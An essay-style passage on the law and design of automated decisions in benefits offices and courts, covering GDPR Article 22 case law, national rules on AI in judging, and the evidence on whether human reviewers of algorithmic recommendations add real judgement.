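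A benefits office could therefore use a program to enforce a strict deadline if a statute allowed it. A program that decided whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing a deadline would have to read her hospital record, so the office would need either her explicit consent or a statute with a strong enough public purpose. A parliament that wanted automated appeals could probably pass such a statute.

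Other countries have similar rules. China's 2021 data law lets people reject a decision made solely by a machine if it significantly affects them. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty that is not yet in force, would forbid such a decision only if it was made without considering the person's views. A language model that processed the person's letter might meet that requirement without any human involvement. Shany thinks the right to a human decision is becoming a universal human right, though he acknowledges that laws differ on which decisions it covers and how involved a human must be.

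### Two rulings on credit scores

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the program recommends. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had little protection, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing. The court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, not just a right to opt out.

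Suppose a contractor's program gives our claimant a 30 per cent chance of having good cause, and the official almost always follows such scores. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score probably counts as the decision. The answer is less clear if the official departs from one score in ten, because the court did not say how heavily someone has to rely on a score before it counts as the decision.

In 2025 the same court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed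 that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show those secrets to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

This could help the woman in hospital more than a page of well-written reasons would. She could learn that the program would have accepted her appeal if she had spent five more days in hospital or if her sister had lived abroad. She could then argue that five days should not matter so much, or that her sister could not have helped her anyway.

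### Changes to the law in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. According to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

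EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but they cannot begin negotiating with the European Parliament until it has also agreed a position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expects that to happen in February. Article 22 therefore still had its original wording in early December 2026.

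The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version, which came close to banning automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most kinds of automated decision if they tell the people affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

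The Act applies its looser rules to a program that counts days and its stricter rules to one that reads a hospital record, but it draws this distinction almost by accident. If a man missed his deadline because he was searching for his missing daughter, his appeal would need as much moral judgement as one based on a hospital record. Only the looser rules would protect him, though, because his excuse contains no health information.

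### Germany's test of discretion

German administrative law comes closer to restricting automation by the kind of thinking a decision requires. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice between lawful outcomes, as when an office "may" grant something under a statute. A margin of assessment exists where courts defer to an official's evaluation, such as an examiner's marking.

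German lawyers define "discretion" and "margin of assessment" narrowly, and the good-cause question usually involves neither. Someone who misses a statutory deadline "without fault" is entitled to have it reopened, so the authority has no discretion to refuse. Courts also decide for themselves what counts as fault, so the official usually has no margin of assessment. In German legal theory the question has one right answer, even though two careful officials might disagree about the sister and the unposted form. Section 35a may therefore allow a machine to make a decision that most people would say needs judgement.

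Under a separate rule for benefits, an office may automate a decision completely if nothing about the case calls for an official. It must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the program would otherwise miss. This rule suits our claimant better because her letter about the hospital would be a reason to involve an official, but the office still needs a way to notice that the letter matters.

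### What courts have told judges

Courts have had to decide how far a judge may rely on a machine. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis complained that the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

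The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It said judges could consider the score but could not use it to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, or treat it as the deciding factor. It also required written warnings to judges, including that the method was a trade secret and that some studies had questioned how the scores treated minority offenders. The court accepted that Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence. In principle, the ruling reserves the decision for the judge, but a defendant will struggle to show that a score was the deciding factor if the judge can list other reasons.

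Colombia's constitutional court similarly ruled in 2024 that judges may use ChatGPT for support but not as a substitute for their own reasoning. In India, the Kerala High Court was stricter with its district courts. Its 2025 policy bars them from using AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment, and requires them to keep a record of each use. Compliance with the Colombian ruling depends more on whether judges did their own reasoning.

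The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. It classes these systems as high-risk rather than banning them, so developers must meet special requirements. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's preamble adds that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble is not binding in itself. The Act also treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, so it would probably cover a program that decided the claimant's appeal.

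These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament voted in June to postpone parts of the Act, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for high-risk systems of this kind is 2 December 2027. Until then, a European claimant has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

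### Machines that already decide

The best-known AI judge, Estonia's, does not exist. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for disputes worth less than €7,000, and many articles repeated the story. Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it had no such project. It had been looking at ways to automate parts of the courts' work, such as the procedure for undisputed payment claims.

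Germany has let computers process debt claims for decades. A creditor can apply for a payment order, and the court issues it without examining whether the debt is real. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the dispute can go to a judge. The system works well when the debtor owes the money or knows how to object, but someone who spends those two weeks in hospital may miss the deadline, as they might any other short one.

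The two German drafting tools are OLGA, which handles appeals about diesel emissions in Stuttgart, and Frauke, which handles claims about delayed flights in Frankfurt. Both leave the decision to the judge, because the constitution gives judicial power to "the judges", which German lawyers generally take to mean human beings. This makes sense for flights, because the amount of compensation is fixed and the main dispute is often whether something like bad weather excused the airline.

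Automation has gone further in private disputes. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, says that eBay settles 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them reportedly without human intervention. He also describes an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association and its international division have offered since late 2025. It handles construction disputes over modest sums between two parties who rely only on documents. The program assesses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning before issuing the award.

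Both sides have to agree to use it. A losing company might still ask a court to refuse to enforce the award, arguing that machine-made awards conflict with public policy. The human reviewer weakens that objection, but Vos thinks the risk could put some companies off.

### Rules, stakes and reversibility

None of these laws is based on a complete theory of which decisions people should keep. The simplest proposal is to have machines apply rules and people apply standards. In the hospital example, a program would enforce the strict deadline and an official would decide what counts as good cause. The official would consider the argument about the sister, but a program could still reject the unconscious claimant, whose case is the best reason to doubt the rule. An official would also have to spend time on a woman who was in hospital for all 28 days and sent in the record to prove it, although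 nobody would seriously dispute her excuse.

An office could avoid both problems by letting the program accept late appeals but not reject them. A person would then have to make every rejection, whether the law contained a rule or a standard. The arrangement works for benefits because no other claimant loses when the office accepts an appeal. It would not work in a court dispute between a landlord and a tenant, since any decision for one goes against the other.

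Another proposal is to automate only low-stakes decisions. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran suggested something like this after their experiments with GPT models, and the arbitrators' financial limit is one version of it. Money is a reasonable measure of what is at stake between two building firms, but it works less well for benefits, since £60 a week is trivial to the office but may be the claimant's food budget. To find out how much is at stake for her, an official has to learn something about her life, which is already a good part of deciding the appeal.

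Reversibility seems a better guide. A court that wrongly removes a baby from his mother cannot give them back his first year. An office that wrongly refuses a benefit can pay the arrears, but they will not get the claimant's flat back if she has lost it in the meantime. The office could make the decision more reversible by continuing to pay her until a person had reviewed the case. The government would then have to decide how much it was willing to spend on limiting the harm from errors, since it would never recover some of those payments.

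### Consent and Sir Geoffrey Vos

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads the civil courts of England and Wales, has changed his mind about whether consent could be the dividing line. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Vos (2024) arranged decisions on a spectrum from mechanical tasks, such as calculating pensions, benefits and injury damages, to "peculiarly human" cases, such as whether to take a child from her parents, switch off life support, or treat a murderer more leniently because he was provoked.

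He thought then that requiring consent "would serve no practical purpose", because organisations would collect it as routinely as websites collect consent to cookies. He also doubted that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights would help. That article guarantees a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal", and he thought developers might one day show that an AI system was fair and impartial. He suggested discussing a new right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy, though he admitted that identifying those decisions would be hard.

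By April 2026, Vos considered it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he gave compensation for injuries as an example and noted that a group of French lawyers had recommended considering AI for the same work. He wanted people to give up a human judge only with their "fully informed consent" and after legislation. In August he went further and told an audience in Sydney that resisting machine-made judgments without such consent was essential to the rule of law. He now thought an AI system could "probably never" be an independent and impartial tribunal under Article 6, though he acknowledged that others disagree.

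His 2024 objection still applies to his 2026 proposal. In the April lecture he predicted that people's acceptance of machine decisions would "rapidly become automatic" once they saw how much quicker and cheaper they were. That seems similar to how people accept cookies on websites. A building firm with a lawyer can weigh a quick award against a slow hearing, so its consent is meaningful, but a claimant who cannot pay her rent is not free to make that choice.

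Vos applies the consent requirement only to courts. He says a government may use AI to calculate a pension because the pensioner can still challenge the result before a judge, whereas she cannot challenge a final judgment. On that view, a benefits office could let a program reject the late appeal without the claimant's consent, provided she could take the rejection to a human judge.

### The last word

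Perhaps the most popular compromise is to guarantee an appeal to a human. A machine decides most cases quickly, and judges spend their time on people who think it got theirs wrong. Vos raises the possibility of keeping a final appeal to a human judge in every case, but does not decide whether the law should require one. But many people do not appeal. Our claimant missed her first deadline because she was ill, and if she is still ill, she may also miss the deadline for appealing against the program's decision.

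An office could automatically send every rejection to a human reviewer, which the German payment system does not do. That would protect the appellant, but reviewers would have to read half of all late appeals if the program rejected that many. The work saved would depend on how many appeals were clearly justified.

In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) gives another reason why human appeals matter. He says a machine's decision reflects "the state of intelligence at a given point in time", and human thinking may stop shaping the law if people can no longer check or second-guess that decision. If a machine had decided the Dutch childcare benefits cases without human review, the Council of State might never have softened its all-or-nothing reading of the statute in 2019.

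This worry can be overstated. Developers can retrain a model, legislatures can change statutes, and a language model can propose a new reading of an old law if asked. Most judgments apply settled rules to ordinary facts and don't develop the law. The argument is therefore stronger for keeping human judges in the higher courts than for having people decide every benefits claim.

But higher courts can only develop the law from the cases that reach them. If most people accept a quick answer from a machine, judges may never hear from the woman who hid her illness from her sister, and so never consider whether privacy should count as an excuse. Private arbitration already takes many commercial disputes out of the courts, and arbitrators usually don't publish their awards. A benefits system could reduce the loss by publishing its program's decisions and sending a sample of unusual appeals to a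 tribunal, even when the claimant hadn't asked for this.

### Lord Sumption's refusal

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, opposes letting machines judge at all. In an article he wrote in June 2026, summarised in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he argues that judging cannot be "reduced to mere analytical logic" because a judge's impressions and "moral and emotional response" also matter. He says AI cannot empathise with people's "failings and their follies", and he expects people to accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine.

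Jack Kieffaber, who imagined a country with an AI judge, would object to the emotional response that Lord Sumption values in human judges. If a judge's emotions can change the result, two people with the same case may get different answers, and neither can know beforehand what the law requires of them. In Kieffaber's country, they could find out from Judge.AI in advance. Kieffaber could cite the war crimes experiment, in which sympathy for a remorseful defendant seems to have swayed the federal judges.

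In the hospital example, the claimant is better off with Kieffaber's machine when the deadline is strict, because she could ask on day 20 whether posting the form on day 27 would be soon enough and rely on the answer. Lord Sumption has a point about good cause, since an official who has looked after a sick parent may understand why a woman just out of hospital left an envelope on the kitchen table for a week. But he assumes that the judge's emotional response will be a good one, and another official may have gone to work with pneumonia and see no excuse.

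His prediction about public acceptance fits the experiments in which Americans rated an algorithm's procedure less fair than a human's, though they did not seem to object mainly in moral cases. Vos expects younger people to be less hostile to machine decisions than most lawyers are. If he is right, an argument from public confidence will weaken over time, but the argument from empathy will not.

Even Lord Sumption would let judges use AI to summarise large volumes of evidence, such as the documents in a complex fraud case, if they check its work for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity". Vos says the hardest line to draw is between decisions a machine makes and decisions it assists, because software that researches the law can also recommend who should win. A summary can influence the result without the judge noticing. If it mentions that the claimant had a sister nearby but omits that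 they had not spoken for ten years, the judge will base the final decision on a misleading account.

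## Does a human in the loop supply the missing judgement?

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve a machine's decision, or be able to change it. Lawmakers like the arrangement because it could combine a machine's speed with a person's conscience. If a program recommends rejecting the late appeal from the woman in hospital, an official reads the recommendation and decides whether to send the rejection letter. The official adds moral judgement only if she forms her own view of what it was fair to expect of the claimant and can act on that view. An official who does neither may still satisfy a law that only requires a person to be involved.

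### Four jobs for one official

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated process, and complain that lawmakers rarely say which one they have in mind. A benefits official might be there to catch mistakes, such as a miscounted date. She might be there to show mercy, which is part of what they call situational correction, meaning adjusting a result that suits most people but not this one. Their example is medical software that assumes a patient can have a blood transfusion, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The office might also want someone to take responsibility, or just to reassure the public that a person is involved.

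These jobs require different powers. As Crootof and colleagues point out, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand how the machine reached them but need not be able to change them, and someone who is there to take the blame needs no power.

The jobs also conflict. The official catches errors by checking that the program followed the rule, but she has to depart from the rule to show mercy. If her manager counts how many wrong dates she finds, she will look at dates and not at what the claimant wrote about her sister. An official whose job is to reassure people will also be reluctant to announce that the program keeps making mistakes. Crootof and colleagues accept that one person often has several roles and say that lawmakers may have to balance them. Hardly anyone could do all four jobs well with 40 appeals to get through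 in a day.

Engineers have worried about this kind of arrangement since at least 1951, when a report on air traffic control listed what people do better and what machines do better. Crootof and colleagues call assigning tasks from such lists a trap, because people and machines affect each other's work. A badly designed pairing can combine a person's slowness with a machine's rigidity.

Even so, human review can be much better than no review. Michigan's MIDAS system was wrong in 93 per cent of the fraud accusations it made by itself, but Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44 per cent when a person reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others in other ways. If review does explain the whole difference, it roughly halved the error rate but still let many false accusations through.

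### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or act on its advice despite evidence against it. An official might overlook a missing page of the hospital record because the program did not flag it. Or she might accept the program's finding that the claimant telephoned the office in the first week, although the call log in the file has someone else's name on it.

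Experts make these mistakes too, and training reduces them but doesn't eliminate them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, officers arrested a man because of a plainly wrong match.

Reviewing a program's decisions may be harder than making the decisions oneself. An office usually buys a program because it expects the program to be more accurate than its staff, and then asks the same staff to spot the program's errors. Green says that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This argument is strong for predictions but weaker for judgements of fairness. An official who is worse than the program at predicting which appeals a tribunal will allow may still see at once that a particular rejection is cruel.

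To see that, she needs time and something to read besides the recommendation. Under Nevada's plan for five-minute unemployment rulings, the human referee could do little more than check that the recommendation made sense on its own terms. If the program had also summarised the file, the recommendation could seem sensible even if its summary left out something important.

In the experiments Green reviews, explanations did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions, though lawmakers often hope they will. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one study even when they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. This is a particular worry with language models, which can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer. An official who sees only a score of 30 per cent has to think of the reasons herself, whereas if a model gives her three good paragraphs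 about why the sister should have posted the form, she has to notice what they leave out.

A machine can also change what a reviewer thinks about without changing her view of the facts. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail or sentencing decisions, and gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. If something similar happens in a benefits office, a score for "likelihood of avoidable delay" will lead officials to think more about how avoidable the delay was and less about whether the claimant deserved some privacy.

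### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Crootof and colleagues explain that this protects the system and the people who designed, bought and installed it.

They give the example of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. A new touchscreen navigation system let crew members transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it, and the notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The navy blamed the captain and charged him with homicide. It then spent nearly half a billion dollars putting a modified version of the system into more destroyers.

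After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police investigation. So did the police chief, whose department disciplined the detective. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more responsibility than the officers for choosing to use it.

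A benefits official who signs the program's letters is in a similar position. Her name is on any cruel rejection she approves, but if she overturns too many rejections, she falls behind and her manager asks why she thinks she knows better than the software. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an essay on American bills that would require human involvement, asks what pressure workers face to accept recommendations and whether they have a right to reject them. Without that right, she is responsible only in the sense that she gets the blame.

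### Green's survey and what came after

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and policies on human oversight. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed that people kept their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that people could not reliably do what any of them required. He also thought the policies did harm by making officials and the public feel safe about using bad algorithms.

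Green also found the policies' logic circular. Some guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer rarely disagrees with the algorithm, which encourages offices to look for disagreement. But if an algorithm needs frequent correction, Green says, the office should improve it or stop using it. He makes a related criticism of the Wisconsin ruling on Eric Loomis's risk score. If a score may only support a sentence that the judge would have passed anyway, there is no reason to have one, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

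Much of the evidence available to Green came from laboratory experiments. Field studies suggest that judges ignore much of the advice they get, so automation bias is not always the main problem. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find that judges often override the scores, and that there is little evidence on when overriding improves or worsens decisions.

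The clearest numbers come from the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, whose interim data Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The assessment produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in cases chosen at random. The table gives the share of cases in which the judge's decision differed from the recommendation.

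| Recommendation | Judge had not seen it | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

Seeing the recommendation moved the judge only slightly towards it. Overall disagreement fell from 30 to 24 per cent of cases, and the judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. The judge demanded cash bail about as often as before, in roughly a quarter of cases. The score alone did worse than the judge, and so did a language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested in 2024, though newer language models might do better. Keeping the judge in the loop was therefore worthwhile, but nobody could show that the score helped, since seeing it did not make the judge more accurate.

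### When a recommendation takes the blame

Judges in Kentucky had long seen a risk score before deciding on bail. The version used from March 2011, reproduced in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. From June 2011, judges were also advised to be lenient if the score was below a cut-off. If they had followed every recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent.

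Albright (2025) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, where a recommendation was most likely to matter. Judges had already seen scores before the recommendations were introduced, so the effect came from the advice rather than from new information about the defendants. Albright thinks the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could say they had followed official advice if a released defendant committed a crime.

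This is the moral crumple zone in reverse, since some of the blame for the person's decision shifts to the machine. That shift may have made the judges more merciful. A judge who thinks a defendant should go home, but fears the headlines if he offends again, finds it easier to act on her conscience when a form also recommends release. The same protection would be dangerous if the form recommended jail, because a judge could then set aside her doubts about locking someone up just as easily.

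Something similar may have happened in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For sex offenders, a high score allowed judges to exceed the usual maximum, and the guidelines did not recommend leniency for any score. Sentences still fell on average. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Many judges told them in interviews that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have.

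### Mercy or prejudice?

Virginia's courts also used a score that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes. Offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Total imprisonment for these crimes did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that reoffending fell.

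Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores. If judges had followed every recommendation, defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, and their relative sentence length would have risen by 53 per cent. The actual increases were four points and 12 per cent. Courts have traditionally considered young people less to blame for what they do, and the judges seem to have kept doing so despite the high scores.

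That looks like moral judgement of a kind the score could not supply, since it measured only risk. It also complicates the case against human judges. Researchers who compare judges with algorithms usually count releasing a high-risk defendant as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac point out that some of these "mistakes" may come from a reluctance to jail teenagers, even in bail cases, where the law requires judges to consider only risk. The later version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also concludes that the pattern of departures suggests judges had other aims.

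The score had no detectable effect on racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges used their discretion unequally. They were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

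A count of overrides cannot separate mercy from prejudice, since both appear in the data as departures from the score. Researchers could tell them apart by giving judges files that differ in only one detail. Leniency that depends on the defendant's age but not his race fits a moral view that the judge could defend in public, while leniency that depends on his race does not. Many judges would have to take part, because each should see only one version of a file.

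A study could also distinguish mercy from error. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old with a high risk score. She may think the score is wrong about him, or she may accept the risk because he is 19. Researchers could then check whether the young people she released reoffended as often as the score predicted. If they did, showing her this result should make her stricter if she had misjudged the risk, but might not if she was being merciful. Asking judges to write down their reasons before they know the outcome would also help, provided researchers checked whether they applied the same reasons to everyone.

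None of these tests would show which considerations ought to count. Nearly everyone agrees that race should not count, but people disagree about whether youth should, and a victim of the 19-year-old might reasonably call the judge's mercy a bias in favour of the young. Researchers can find out that a judge cares about age, but someone then has to decide whether she should.

### Child protection in Allegheny County

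Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score predicts whether a child is likely to be taken from home within two years. The county says that the score does not "dictate" decisions and that supervisors have full discretion. Green is generally sceptical of such assurances, but cites an evaluation by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

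This is good evidence that automation bias is not inevitable. A screener who knows what a caller has alleged can check the score against it, whereas an official who has only the program's summary cannot. A low score for a child with a reported broken arm will look odd to the screener, and so will a very high score for a child whose neighbour complained about a messy garden.

Overriding a wrong score is mostly a matter of getting the facts right. The moral question can arise when the score is correct. A family may have a high risk of losing a child, but an investigation would frighten the children and drive away the grandmother who has been holding the family together. A screener who recognises this has to decide how much risk justifies the intrusion. A record of how often staff caught wrong scores would not show whether they make that decision well.

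According to Green, the county has also required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This should discourage careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the score easier than disagreeing, because a screener can accept a score without explanation but must justify an override and wait for a supervisor. An office that wanted independent judgement would sometimes ask staff for reasons when they agreed with the score too.

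### Losing the skill

People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, which automation researchers call skill fade. This is a problem for human oversight because the reviewer has to step in when the system can't handle a case. Crootof and colleagues describe how American railway regulators deal with related problems. The regulators require designers of certain train control systems to keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, so that she doesn't lose track of what is happening or rely too heavily on the machine.

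Moral judgement may not fade the way skill at driving a train does. Officials still make moral judgements at home, about their children and neighbours, however many appeals a program decides. If the program took over the routine cases, officials might even get more practice, since they would spend their days on the hard ones. An official who used to count dates all morning could instead think about what an office may expect of sick people.

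But judging late appeals also depends on having seen a lot of them. An official who sees only the cases that a program refers to her will lose her sense of what an ordinary excuse looks like, and new recruits will never acquire it. She may also lose the habit of noticing difficult letters, because the program selects them for her and she gets no practice in finding one among 50 that look routine. The program would class the letter from the man searching for his missing daughter as routine, so she would never read it.

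An office could protect against this by having each official decide a few ordinary appeals every week without seeing what the program recommends. This would take up some of the time the program saves, but the office would also learn how often its staff and the program disagree.

### Designs that might work better

The simplest improvement is to have the person decide first. Green reports that people make better use of an algorithm if they have to give a preliminary answer before seeing its suggestion. Lord Justice Birss already knew what he wanted to say when he asked ChatGPT for a paragraph of law, so he could tell whether it was right. In a benefits office, the official would read the claimant's letter, write down a provisional decision and one reason for it, and only then look at the program's answer. If the two answers differed, she would have to look at the case again, so the program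 would serve as a check on her haste or prejudice.

It also saves little time, since the official still does all the work she did before. Letting the program accept the obviously good appeals would save some. Suppose she has seven hours for 40 appeals, or about ten minutes each. If the program accepts 30 of them, she has 42 minutes for each of the other ten. But a manager will be tempted to send her 40 difficult appeals instead. A rule, such as a maximum number of reviews a day, has to protect the extra time.

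Random audits could show whether review is working. Suppose an office rejects 10,000 appeals a year and 500 of those rejections are wrong. If a second official, who cannot see the earlier decision, reconsiders 200 rejections picked at random, she should find about ten of the mistakes. That would be enough to alert the office to a problem, but it would leave about 490 people without their money. The second official therefore also needs the power to reopen similar cases. Otherwise the office could correct a few cases and carry on as before, as happened with Robodebt.

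An office could also add deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewers' work and count how many they catch, as long as it stopped the resulting letters from going out. It should include a few recommendations that are legally correct but harsh. If reviewers caught every wrong date but passed every harsh decision, the office would know that nobody was exercising mercy.

The reviewer's reasons need checking as well. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American courts oversee government agencies that know more about their subject than judges do. A court may be unable to tell whether an agency made the best decision, but it can check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not just plausible ones it thought of afterwards. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI systems that help govern other AI systems, and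 they would suit human reviewers too. A tribunal could ask the reviewer which documents she opened and for how long. If she approved a six-page file in eight seconds, the tribunal should give her approval no weight.

Green would go further and focus mainly on institutions. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. It could not start using the algorithm until the public had been able to examine the justification and a democratic process had approved it. He admits that better training and design may improve oversight somewhat, but he doesn't want governments to assume they will.

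### Before, after and above the loop

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, thinks the law has asked too much of the person in the loop. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he reviews the purposes the right is supposed to serve, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human agency more broadly, by involving people before, after and above the loop. In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says having a person in the loop may be a good start, "but often it won't work", because it does not necessarily prevent bias or error.

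For late appeals, his idea might mean that claimants and frontline staff help decide what the program should treat as a good excuse before the office starts using it. After a decision, a claimant could put her case to someone who could change the result. Above the loop, an independent body could inspect the program and shut it down. These people would have powers that a reviewer with a queue of recommendations lacks. A claimants' group might have pointed out at the start that some people hide an illness from their families, and then no official would have needed to notice it late on a Friday.

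"Failed on all counts" seems too strong. Human review may have halved the false accusations in Michigan, screeners in Allegheny County caught many errors, and judges in Virginia kept some young people out of prison. In each case people had real discretion, which a right to a human decision does not guarantee, so Adams-Prassl could reply that these cases support his view. Even so, the examples suggest that the law should strengthen the reviewer's position as well as add people elsewhere.

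His alternative also depends on the people whose judgement it is meant to replace. Nobody consulted in advance will think of every excuse, and an inspector who looks at averages may never notice a few unusual cases. Officials who read claimants' letters, like Colleen Taylor in Australia, are often the first to see that the program is treating some group of people badly. If she had been able to suspend the debts she doubted until somebody outside her department had reviewed them, her managers could not simply have ignored her emails.
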